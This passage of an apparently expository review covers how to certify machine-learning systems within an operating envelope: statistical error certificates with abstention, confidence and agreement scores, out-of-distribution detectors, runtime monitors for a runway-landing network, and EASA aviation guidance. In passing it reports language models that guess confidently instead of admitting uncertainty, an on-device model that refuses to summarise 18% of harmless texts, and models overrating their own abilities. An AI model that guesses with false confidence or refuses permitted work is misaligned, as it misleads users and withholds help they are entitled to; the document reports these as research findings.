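Kotte tested how often language models can get such a certificate. The six models tested were open models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma and Ministral families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Across eight datasets, they had to find names in text, extract data into a fixed format, and answer factual questions and multiple-choice exam questions. Kotte combined the models and datasets with up to six confidence scores and tried each combination at several target error rates between 5% and 20%, which gave 716 configurations. For tasks with part marks, the error rate was the average share of marks lost. Each certificate had to hold with 90% confidence.

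Three statistical bounds competed. Hoeffding's bound adds a margin to the observed error rate that depends only on the number n of answered cases:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With δ at 10% and 1,000 answers, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. The empirical Bernstein bound also accounts for how much the losses vary, so its margin is smaller when nearly all of them are alike. The third method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, case by case, that the loss will be below the target. If the true error rate is above the target, the gambler cannot expect to profit and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten units, so reaching ten units certifies the threshold.

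Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations (7.1%), Bernstein's 72 (10.1%) and the betting method 80 (11.2%). None of these certificates failed on the test cases in the main run, and over five random splits of the data, only one of the betting method's 409 certificates failed. But the certificates applied only to the dataset they came from, and thresholds that Kotte moved to another dataset mostly missed the target.

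The numbers are low mainly because the models were often wrong. On seven of the eight datasets, the average error rate was between 33% and 80%, far above any of the targets. To meet a 10% target on these datasets, the models would have to decline at least 26% to 78% of inputs, depending on the dataset. On the eighth, data extraction, the average loss was 3.3%. The betting method certified 72 of the 88 configurations whose losses varied little, but only 8 of the other 628. Where all three methods succeeded, the systems declined only 6% to 8% of inputs on average. Most certificates thus seem to have gone to systems that were already close to the target, and abstention rarely made an inaccurate system certifiable.

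Kotte goes too far in concluding that the difficulty depends on the error rate relative to the target, not on the bound or the score. The floor is the minimum share of questions a system must decline, and even on the hardest dataset a perfect score would have let the models answer about 22% of the questions. If nothing got a certificate there, the scores or the tests must also have been inadequate.

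The tests were probably part of the problem. Kotte's search starts from the highest threshold that at least 20 calibration cases pass, and stops at the first failure. With exactly 20 cases, none of the three methods can certify even a 20% target when all 20 answers are right, so a configuration could get past the first step only if many answers shared the top scores. The calibration sets were also small for such cautious bounds. Each set of 400 exam questions had 240 for calibration, and Hoeffding's bound cannot certify a 5% target on 240 cases even if the model makes no errors. For answers that are either right or wrong, the exact binomial test from *Learn then Test* needs 22 correct answers and no errors to certify a 10% target at this confidence, while Hoeffding's bound needs 150.

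Looser targets helped somewhat. With a 40% error target, the best bound certified 28% of configurations for finding names, 19% for exam questions and 13% for factual questions. Few people would call a system with 40% errors safe, but Kotte suggests such a guarantee could help sort cases before someone checks them.

### Confidence and agreement as scores

The scores in Kotte's experiment were mostly weak. Two of them used the probabilities that a model gives to the words it produces, the closest equivalent to softmax response. These two reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for data extraction, but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the other seven datasets, often no better than chance. A likely reason is that an answer can be worded in many ways, so a model can give a low probability to the wording of a correct answer or a high probability to the wording of a wrong one.

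Agreement across samples did better. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and measures how often the answers match. With ten samples per question, agreement was the best score on seven of the eight datasets. Its AUROC was about 0.8 on factual questions but only 0.60 on science and mathematics exam questions. Combining several scores improved the AUROC slightly on average, but did not certify any configurations beyond those already certified using a single score.

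Checking whether repeated answers agree should catch errors best when the model lacks the information and its guesses vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, so comparing them would have exposed the guessing. But when they asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in all ten attempts, though the right answer is 1. An error like this comes from a weakness in how the model handles the task, and several samples can easily agree on it.

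The consistent failures in *Humanity's First Exam* limit how much the best models can gain from declining when repeated runs disagree. Suppose a system declines whenever four runs disagree, and the wrong answers to a prompt are always the same. GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly always fails on all four runs or on none, would decline only about 0.4% of prompts, and its error rate would fall from 2.2% to about 2.1%. For GPT-6.2 Sol, which fails intermittently more often, the same rule would cut the error rate from 2.7% to about 1.6%. The rule would catch more errors if the wrong answers differed from run to run, but a model that no longer fails intermittently still has less to gain from repeated sampling.

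### What models report about themselves

Asking the model directly would take less computation than sampling. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested this with 38 language models and 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it.

The correlation between a model's rating and its accuracy was −0.185. A perfect guide to success would have a strongly negative correlation, since harder problems should have lower accuracy. The weak average hides a pattern that matters for drawing an envelope:

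| Model's own rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% |

The models could identify the problems they were most likely to get wrong, but their difficulty ratings for the rest did little to predict which ones they would solve. Limiting the envelope to the problems they rated easiest would reduce the error rate from 40% to 33%, but the models would have to decline about three quarters of the problems.

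Akimitsu also added irrelevant text to each problem without changing the answer. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems about 0.2 points easier, a difference that could well be chance. The drop in accuracy was clearer, and it was larger on the problems the models had rated easiest (17.6 points) than on those they had rated hardest (6.1 points). Part of that gap arises because a model that never solves a problem cannot get worse at it. But a user who trusted the low difficulty ratings would have been most exposed to the extra errors.

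The wrong answers did not look wrong either. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the models gave one about 93% of the time without the irrelevant passage and 92% with it, and the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 86% and 85% of cases, respectively. The models reasoned just as fluently from a mistaken starting point, so a check for completeness and coherence would have missed most of these errors.

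Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, measured this resemblance for an on-device Apple model with about 3 billion parameters. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. They then took 3,019 short, high-confidence answers from the model, of which 2,161 were wrong. They trained a classifier to tell right from wrong using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging. Its AUROC was 0.55 for this model and between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other small models.

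The Apple model also declined at the wrong times. It confidently answered 69% of questions that rested on a false premise, such as the properties of something that does not exist, and refused to summarise 18% of harmless texts. Comparing five samples worked much better than relying on a single answer, with an AUROC of 0.75 on factual questions and 0.79 on arithmetic problems. Declining when samples disagreed raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 43% to 83%. About one in six of those answers was still wrong, so such an envelope would be of little use in a hospital.

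These findings show that a model can state its confidence when asked and still not provide a useful score. They come from a very small model and from a mixed group of models tested on one subject, so they do not show that the best current models are equally poor at detecting their own errors.

### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than declining, however small the chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that newer models had largely stopped declining hard questions.

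Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that answers then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, and should decline. A published threshold also lets the same model serve users with different tolerance for error. The paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 with a title that puts the blame on grading more directly, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

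The argument explains why models answer when they should not, but not whether they have the information to do better. A penalty of nine points helps only if the model can tell a 95% chance of being right from an 80% chance. Kalai and colleagues cite some evidence that GPT-4 had this kind of information before its final stages of training, when the probabilities it gave on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, made the match worse. A system that applies its threshold from outside does not need the model to decline on its own, but training must still preserve the model's information about how likely it is to be right.

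Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system without such errors is easy to build. It could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Its envelope would be perfectly sharp but very small. They show that a model that learns the general distribution of language will make errors on facts that have no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, we should expect it to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later training can teach it to decline those questions.

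Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to recognize which questions they could solve. They had a model attempt each question five times to find out whether it could solve it. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly choosing, before it answered, whether to solve the question itself or pass it to a stronger system. Simply instructing models to make this choice had not worked reliably, because they overestimated their abilities.

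Training a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters raised the macro F1 score for its choices in mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the two choices, so a model cannot score well by always making the more common one. Using agreement across five sampled answers scored slightly lower, at 0.78, and required the model to produce all five first. In science, training raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.64. The trained model solved as many problems as before, but training it instead on examples that gave only the correct choice could destroy its ability to solve them.

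The trained model correctly chose whether to attempt a mathematics question 87.8% of the time. Models of this size could solve about 82% of the questions, so attempting every one would have been the right choice about 82% of the time. Training can therefore improve self-assessment, which is useful for deciding when to pay for a stronger model, but the result is still far from accurate enough to find the last 2% of errors.

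### Predicting failure from the question

An assessor predicts from the question alone whether a model will succeed, so it can run before the model does and doesn't depend on the model to decline. The strongest evidence for assessors comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The paper describes questions on 18 scales, including how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge a question requires, how unusual it is and how much material it contains. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales, usually from 0 to 5. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a simple predictor on the ratings and that model's successes and failures.

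The predictor's average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions of familiar kinds, 0.81 on tasks not included in its training, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model given the full text of each question did equally well on familiar kinds of questions, but its performance dropped more on new ones. The predicted probabilities were accurate on average to within about 1 percentage point on familiar kinds and 4 on new benchmarks. The researchers suggest using such predictions to reject risky questions in advance and to define "safety operating areas".

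These figures are better than most of the confidence scores achieved, and they show that language-model errors are far from random across ordinary benchmarks. But GPT-4o got 98.8% right on one benchmark and 34.4% on another, so a predictor could reach a respectable AUROC just by recognising the kind of question. An envelope for a hospital or a bank would already exclude the kinds of question the model answers poorly, so the predictor would have to find the errors among those that remain.

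The four near-identical prompts in a family from *Humanity's First Exam* should get nearly the same ratings on the scales. An assessor that sees only those ratings would therefore predict nearly the same chance of success for all four, even when the model always solves three and always fails the fourth. An assessor that reads the full text could in principle identify what makes the fourth prompt different, but only if the same feature causes failures often enough for the assessor to learn it.

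The drop on new benchmarks is a separate problem. In the bell-curve model above, lowering the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.75 cuts the share of inputs that a system can safely answer from 66% to 32%. A threshold certified on familiar questions would not change to account for this. The assessor would still produce probabilities for questions unlike any it had learned from, and the system would have no sign that they were less trustworthy unless it also tested whether a question was familiar.

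## Can detecting unfamiliar inputs guard the boundary?

A certificate covers new cases only if they resemble the calibration set, so a certified system needs a way to detect those that don't. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input by how unlike the training or calibration data it is, and rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. This doesn't require the right answer, so a detector could also test whether an input falls inside an operating envelope. Guérin and colleagues state the assumption behind this use, which is that a neural network should do well on inputs similar to its training data and badly on others.

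### Two ways to measure familiarity

Many detectors reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. An image classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and uses them in its last step to choose a category. *MahaVar* (2026) describes the standard way to measure distance between features. Developers run the training pictures through the network and average the features of each category c to get its centre μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features vary around their centres and how they vary together. A new input with features z then gets the score

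D²(x) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest centre, rescaled by Σ⁻¹ so that a deviation counts for more in directions where the training pictures vary little. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A picture 5 units from the centre on the first feature scores 25, while one 5 units from the centre on the second scores 0.25.

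The formula suits categories whose features form bell-shaped clusters. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) explains that measuring the distance to nearby training examples, instead of to a centre, does not require such clusters.

Other detectors use the network's final outputs. The network gives each category i a number f_i(x), called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities. A low top probability can serve as a sign of unfamiliarity, just as it can serve as a reason to decline an uncertain answer. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 5, −3 and −4. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep the lost information by using the energy

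E(x) = −log(e^f₁(x) + … + e^f_K(x))

where K is the number of categories. The energies in the example are about −10 and −5. Training tends to lower the energy of the training examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In one of their comparisons, a network that had learned ten kinds of object gave a top probability of 1.00 to a familiar picture and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

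Liu and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. Across six datasets of unfamiliar pictures, an average of 51% also passed with softmax and 33% with energy. When they retrained the network to give high energy to a large collection of unrelated pictures, the energy figure fell to 3.3%.

### Familiar inputs can still get wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues object that even a perfect familiarity test would put the boundary in the wrong place. A model's scope, meaning the set of inputs on which it is correct, includes some unfamiliar inputs and excludes some familiar ones. They show this by brightening test pictures in steps. The network's accuracy falls from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, and nothing marks the step at which the pictures stop being familiar. A detector that rejects the pictures from the first step, where accuracy is 80.4%,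 discards about four right answers for each wrong one. The network also misclassifies some of the original pictures, which a good detector will accept because they look like the training data.

To measure the gap, the researchers took three image collections as familiar and paired each with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new categories, three contained altered pictures (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained pictures that an attacker had subtly changed to cause errors. They tested two networks on each pairing, which made 54 combinations. Because they knew where every picture came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it would miss.

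New categories are the best case for such a detector, because a network trained only to recognize cats and dogs will always misclassify a frog. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most combinations. It missed more errors on altered and attacked pictures, and also rejected many correct answers.

That 7% probably makes the detector look better than it would in most real use, where unfamiliar pictures are far rarer than in such tests. Suppose a network errs on 7% of familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect detector misses 7 of every 107 errors, or 6.5%. If only 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the network makes 100 errors on those and 693 on the other 9,900, so the detector misses 87% of the errors. In both cases the network errs on 7% of the accepted inputs, because even a perfect detector cannot reduce the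 error rate below the rate on familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors, including the distance, softmax and energy methods. The monitors that were best at spotting unfamiliar pictures were not reliably the best at catching errors. The Outside-the-Box monitor, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar pictures. Drawing the boxes around only the training pictures that the network had classified correctly shifts the monitor from detecting unfamiliarity towards detecting errors. This change raised the share of errors caught only slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

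### Why scattered errors are the worst case

If errors are concentrated on rare kinds of input, a familiarity test will catch some of them by accident. The graded system, for example, might fail on the hardest tenth of its inputs partly because few such inputs were in its training data. But if the even system errs equally often on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, rejecting the unfamiliar ones leaves its error rate at 2%.

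The near-identical prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are even harder for a detector. The four prompts in a family resemble the training data almost equally, so a detector will usually accept all four or reject all four, even when the model fails only one. Altered versions of famous riddles are worse, because the model gets them wrong exactly when they look familiar.

The model's internal features may carry more information about such errors than the input does. Guérin and colleagues found that misclassified training pictures often lay outside the main cluster of their category. But such a picture may be close to another category, and a score based on distance to the nearest centre would then accept it.

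Real detectors are also poor at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The distance method had an AUROC of only 0.54 at telling the dogs from familiar pictures, because the network's training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats. Across 14 image models, output-based thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Training on unrelated pictures, as in the energy experiment, can help, but in their tests a similar method cut accuracy on altered, still recognisable pictures by more than 10%.

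Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs from the SNLI dataset. They count this as a failure, but SNLI poses the same three-way question about descriptions of photographs, so the model may well have been right about many of those pairs. In that case, rejecting them would have lowered the answer rate for little gain in safety.

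The threshold is another weak point. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned the thresholds of 24 monitors with and without examples of the threat each would face, such as blur or a new category. The monitors worked best when the tuning data contained both familiar pictures and that threat. A broad mixture of other threats did not make up for its absence. Developers who already have examples of a threat can usually train the model on them, so these are the threats for which they least need a monitor.

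### What a detector can learn without unfamiliar examples

A detector normally learns from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible in principle. It considers a fixed set of possible worlds, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance as its training set grows, whichever of these worlds is the real one.

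If the collection contains every possible world, no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in all of them. In some worlds, the same input can come from a familiar or an unfamiliar source, and the right decision depends on which source produces it more often. The training data contain no information about that. Even without such overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length meets that condition, but this is again of little use because, if nothing else is known about the inputs, a learner can safely accept only those it has already seen.

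Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find more learnable cases by relaxing the definition so that the amount of training data needed may depend on the distribution, with no limit known in advance. In one case, they assume that every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. A detector that accepts exactly those inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and will accept nearly all familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit into a region of limited width, one can calculate in advance how many examples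 are enough. Similar results hold if the two kinds of input do not overlap and one of them has a smoothly varying density. Without a further condition like these, a lack of overlap is not enough even under the relaxed definition, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

These results help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks that pair very different datasets, but they are harder to use in a certificate. A developer cannot establish from familiar data alone that the gap τ exists, and so has to assume it. The required number of examples also grows exponentially with the number of features. Covering a region ten times as wide as τ takes on the order of a hundred examples with two features and a million with six, and neural networks typically use hundreds of features. Even with enough examples, the guarantee covers only where an input came from, not whether the model's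 answer is right.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Since familiarity and correctness differ, a system could monitor both. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, did this for a small neural network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. An image passes through three monitors in turn:

- The operating-domain monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude lie within an approved landing cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, for example, and roll by at most 10 degrees.
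- The unfamiliarity monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual variety) and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor looks at values inside the network just before its output. It rejects a detection if they fall outside boxes drawn around the values from correct detections in training.

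On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network alone was wrong on 20.2%. With all three monitors, wrong outputs got through on 10.5% of images, but the monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of images. Dario and colleagues take the results as evidence that the monitors complement one another, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their individual gains. They also judge that the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

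Their figures look worse when converted into the quantity that an envelope certifies, the error rate among accepted inputs:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors removed | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliarity | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
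| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate at 20.2%. The operating-domain and unfamiliarity monitors barely improved on that, because the network's error rate was almost as high on the images they accepted as on those they rejected. Only the model-scope monitor rejected a clearly larger share of the errors than of the images. Adding the unfamiliarity monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of the images and left the error rate practically unchanged.

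Better components might improve these numbers. Dario and colleagues deliberately used a simple monitor for unfamiliar inputs, and they counted a detection as correct only if it closely matched the runway's position.

The unfamiliarity monitor did much better on images the researchers had corrupted. The network was wrong on 60% of images with medium random noise and 82% with heavy noise, and the monitor rejected every one. The model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the errors under heavy noise, perhaps because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on. The unfamiliarity monitor did worse with medium fog. It rejected 79% of the foggy images, although the network was right on 74% of all foggy images. The network was wrong on 29% of the images the monitor accepted, slightly more than the 26% without a monitor.

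A familiarity test is therefore better suited to stopping a system when its camera fails than to finding the errors it makes on ordinary images. Stopping the system is still useful because a certificate would not cover images from a faulty camera.

### Checking the features inside a landing system

European aviation guidance calls for developers to monitor a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for a network that locates a runway's four corners. The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each one by 384 numbers. The method breaks each description down into a combination of at most eight recurring patterns, called atoms, from a set of 512.

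Some atoms respond to runway markings and edges, others to the look of a particular simulator or satellite source. To separate them, the researchers compared how often each atom appeared in images from four sources. They labelled the half with the most even rates "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". By their measure, contentful atoms accounted for 82% of what the network's final step relied on.

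The monitor checks which atoms are active and rejects the image if too few of the useful ones are. Using 34 atoms on average, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 at telling image crops that contained the runway from crops that contained none of its corners. No correct answer was possible for the second group, so the test resembles a check for new categories more than a search for ordinary errors.

The network's median error on images that contain a runway was 1.9 pixels, but its mean was 4.4, which suggests that a minority of errors were much larger. An error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Valentin and colleagues call their monitor "out-of-model-scope" detection, but they did not test whether it catches these errors.

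A network's reliance on contentful atoms does not reliably indicate its accuracy either. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on them for 80% of its output, almost the same share as the first, yet its mean error was 7.4 pixels. The method's main attraction is that when the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can see which expected feature was missing, whereas a distance score does not show why the image was rejected.

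### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

An image classifier has a known training set and a fixed list of categories, but the developers of most leading language models do not disclose their training data, which cover much of the public web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad data blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers often work around this by treating one dataset as familiar and another as unfamiliar. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), for instance, treats school science questions as familiar and medical exam questions as unfamiliar. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen plenty of medicine, so this tests whether a detector can tell two subjects apart, not whether the model lacks knowledge of one of them.

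Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, could test familiarity directly because they used RedPajama, a family of small open models whose training text of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) is public. For each question, they counted how often its sequences of up to five tokens appeared in that text, then checked whether questions with more common sequences were answered correctly more often.

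The connection was weak. When the models answered general-knowledge questions from memory, the counts had an AUROC of about 0.6. In the bell-curve model of abstention, a score that weak leaves almost no envelope. When the models could copy the answer from a passage, the question's familiarity made no measurable difference. The probability a model gave its own answer was a better guide than the counts in every dataset. Very common answers were often wrong. Combining the counts with the probabilities helped noticeably on one dataset but little on the other two.

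Counting exact wording is a crude measure, since a model can learn a fact from sentences that share few words with the question. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for the best current ones. Still, the result suggests that access to the training data alone would not let anyone predict which questions a model gets wrong.

Detectors that look inside the model have made more progress. As *AP-OOD* (2026) points out, a language model usually has no list of categories for a softmax or energy score to use. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by treating the choice of each next token as a classification, with the whole vocabulary as the categories. It then adapts OOD methods to find wrong answers in reasoning tasks, and reports strong accuracy with no extra training and only one answer from the model.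 Because these detectors are meant to find wrong answers rather than unfamiliar inputs, they are model-scope monitors.

A firm that uses a model for a narrow task can define which inputs are familiar without knowing what the model was trained on. *AP-OOD* gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. Its method uses all the tokens in a text to learn what ordinary inputs look like, and it improved detection of unfamiliar inputs in summarisation and translation. Training a language model further on a firm's own familiar examples can also help it recognise unfamiliar ones, according to a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

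A bank could likewise reject any question unlike those in its calibration set. It would turn away the recipe question even if the model could have handled it well, but would lose nothing by doing so. A loan question with one unusual detail would probably pass, whether or not the model overlooks the detail. The bank would still have to count the errors on accepted questions, and if those errors are scattered, a stricter familiarity threshold would mostly mean that fewer customers get an answer.

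## How do aviation and driverless cars certify an operating domain?

In aviation and road transport, engineers first specify the operating envelope, then collect evidence that the system works inside it. A monitor may check during use that the system stays within the envelope, but it does not set the limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explained how this could work for machine learning in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply it to individual projects until formal rules exist.

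Aviation authorities ask for evidence that the developer specified, built and checked the software with a rigour that matches the harm a failure could do. They do not normally ask for a measured failure rate, because no feasible test could establish one as low as they need, as Butler and Finelli showed. An inspector can trace each piece of ordinary code to a requirement, but a trained network has no such pieces because its behaviour comes from data. EASA therefore adds what it calls learning assurance, which extends the same discipline to the data and the training.

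### From a pilot's task to a camera's limits

One of the concept paper's worked examples is a camera system that guides landings, which EASA studied with the company Daedalean. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the envelope is defined.

The developer starts with a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system, for what task, and what they do if it fails. For example, the system might show a pilot where the runway is, while the pilot flies the aircraft and can ignore the display. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities also ask what the system should not be used for.

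The operational domain lists the conditions for the system as a whole, such as daylight approaches to paved runways with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. EASA uses the term ODD only for the learned component, to mean the operating conditions in which that component is designed to work as intended. The network receives pixels rather than a visibility report, so the developer has to restate the conditions as properties that affect the camera image. These might include the landing cone that Dario and colleagues used, the height of the sun, the range of brightness and the amount of dirt on the lens. If the ODD is narrower than the operational domain, pilots are allowed to use the system in some conditions that the network was not designed for.

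The training and test data have to represent the ODD. Six conditions divided into ten ranges each give a million combinations, far too many to cover with flights. Software testers often compromise by covering every pair of ranges from different conditions. Six conditions form 15 pairs, each with 100 combinations of ranges, or 1,500 in total. One image covers 15 of these, so somewhat more than 100 well-chosen images could cover them all. Such a set could expose a failure that needs a low sun and a dirty lens, but might miss one that also needs a particular roll angle. It also contains few examples of each pair of ranges, so it can reveal only failures that happen nearly every time the two occur together.

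Performance targets come from the consequences of an error. European guidance for large aeroplanes tolerates a "major" failure, which might add significantly to the crew's workload, about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. Suppose that the safety analysis for the landing system allows wrong guidance to go unnoticed on one approach in 100,000. The developer can divide this target between the network and the safeguards around it:

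P(wrong and unnoticed) = P(wrong) × P(unnoticed | wrong)

If the network gives wrong guidance on one approach in 100, the monitors and the pilot together must miss no more than one in 1,000 of those errors. The developer has to measure that miss rate on errors the network actually makes. A monitor that rejects every noisy picture may still miss most errors on clear ones, as the runway experiment showed.

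Robustness tests change the inputs slightly, for instance by adding haze or shifting the camera, and check that the output does not change sharply. In its September paper, EASA also suggests checking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. Once the system is in service, a monitor checks that the aircraft is still inside the ODD, while the operator looks for falling performance and changes in the data. The concept paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the network in flight is the one they tested.

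### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's summary describes it as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act and as a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. A second notice was due in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The second notice is not among the recent AI work that EASA listed in its September 2026 paper.

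A joint group of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is supposed to produce the detailed engineering standard, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In March 2024, EASA described the standard as still in development, and EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention it. Without such a standard, a developer has to agree on the criteria with the authority for each project.

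The 2025 notice covers supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, where it looks for patterns without labels. EASA intends to add generative models, which include the language models behind chat assistants, later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and systems that can operate with no person present. An event programme from EASA (2025) also lists the agency's joint study with Lufthansa of a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model.

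A developer can use some AI tools without proving that they are accurate. EASA explains in its September paper that a tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The tool does need approval, at a level that matches the risk, if people rely on its output in a safety-related task without such a check. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft a list of likely faults and then check each one by other means, but the safety of the repair would depend on those checks.

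### What makes these envelopes feasible

The landing system's task is always to find the corners of a runway, so its error can be measured in pixels and testers can label thousands of images in the same way. A few measurable quantities describe the conditions, and instruments other than the network can measure most of them. A blank display does little harm because the pilot can land by eye or climb away and try again, so the developer can choose a narrow ODD and a strict monitor.

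None of this makes the network's errors follow the conditions in the ODD. Two images taken at the same distance, roll angle and brightness can still differ in tyre marks, shadows and nearby roads. In the runway experiment, the network was wrong almost as often inside the approved landing cone as outside it. The ODD makes testing manageable by defining which images the developer has to sample, but the developer still has to show through testing that errors among those images are rare.

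### Proofs over whole regions

When a system's input is only a few numbers, researchers can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers compressed an early version of that table into 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

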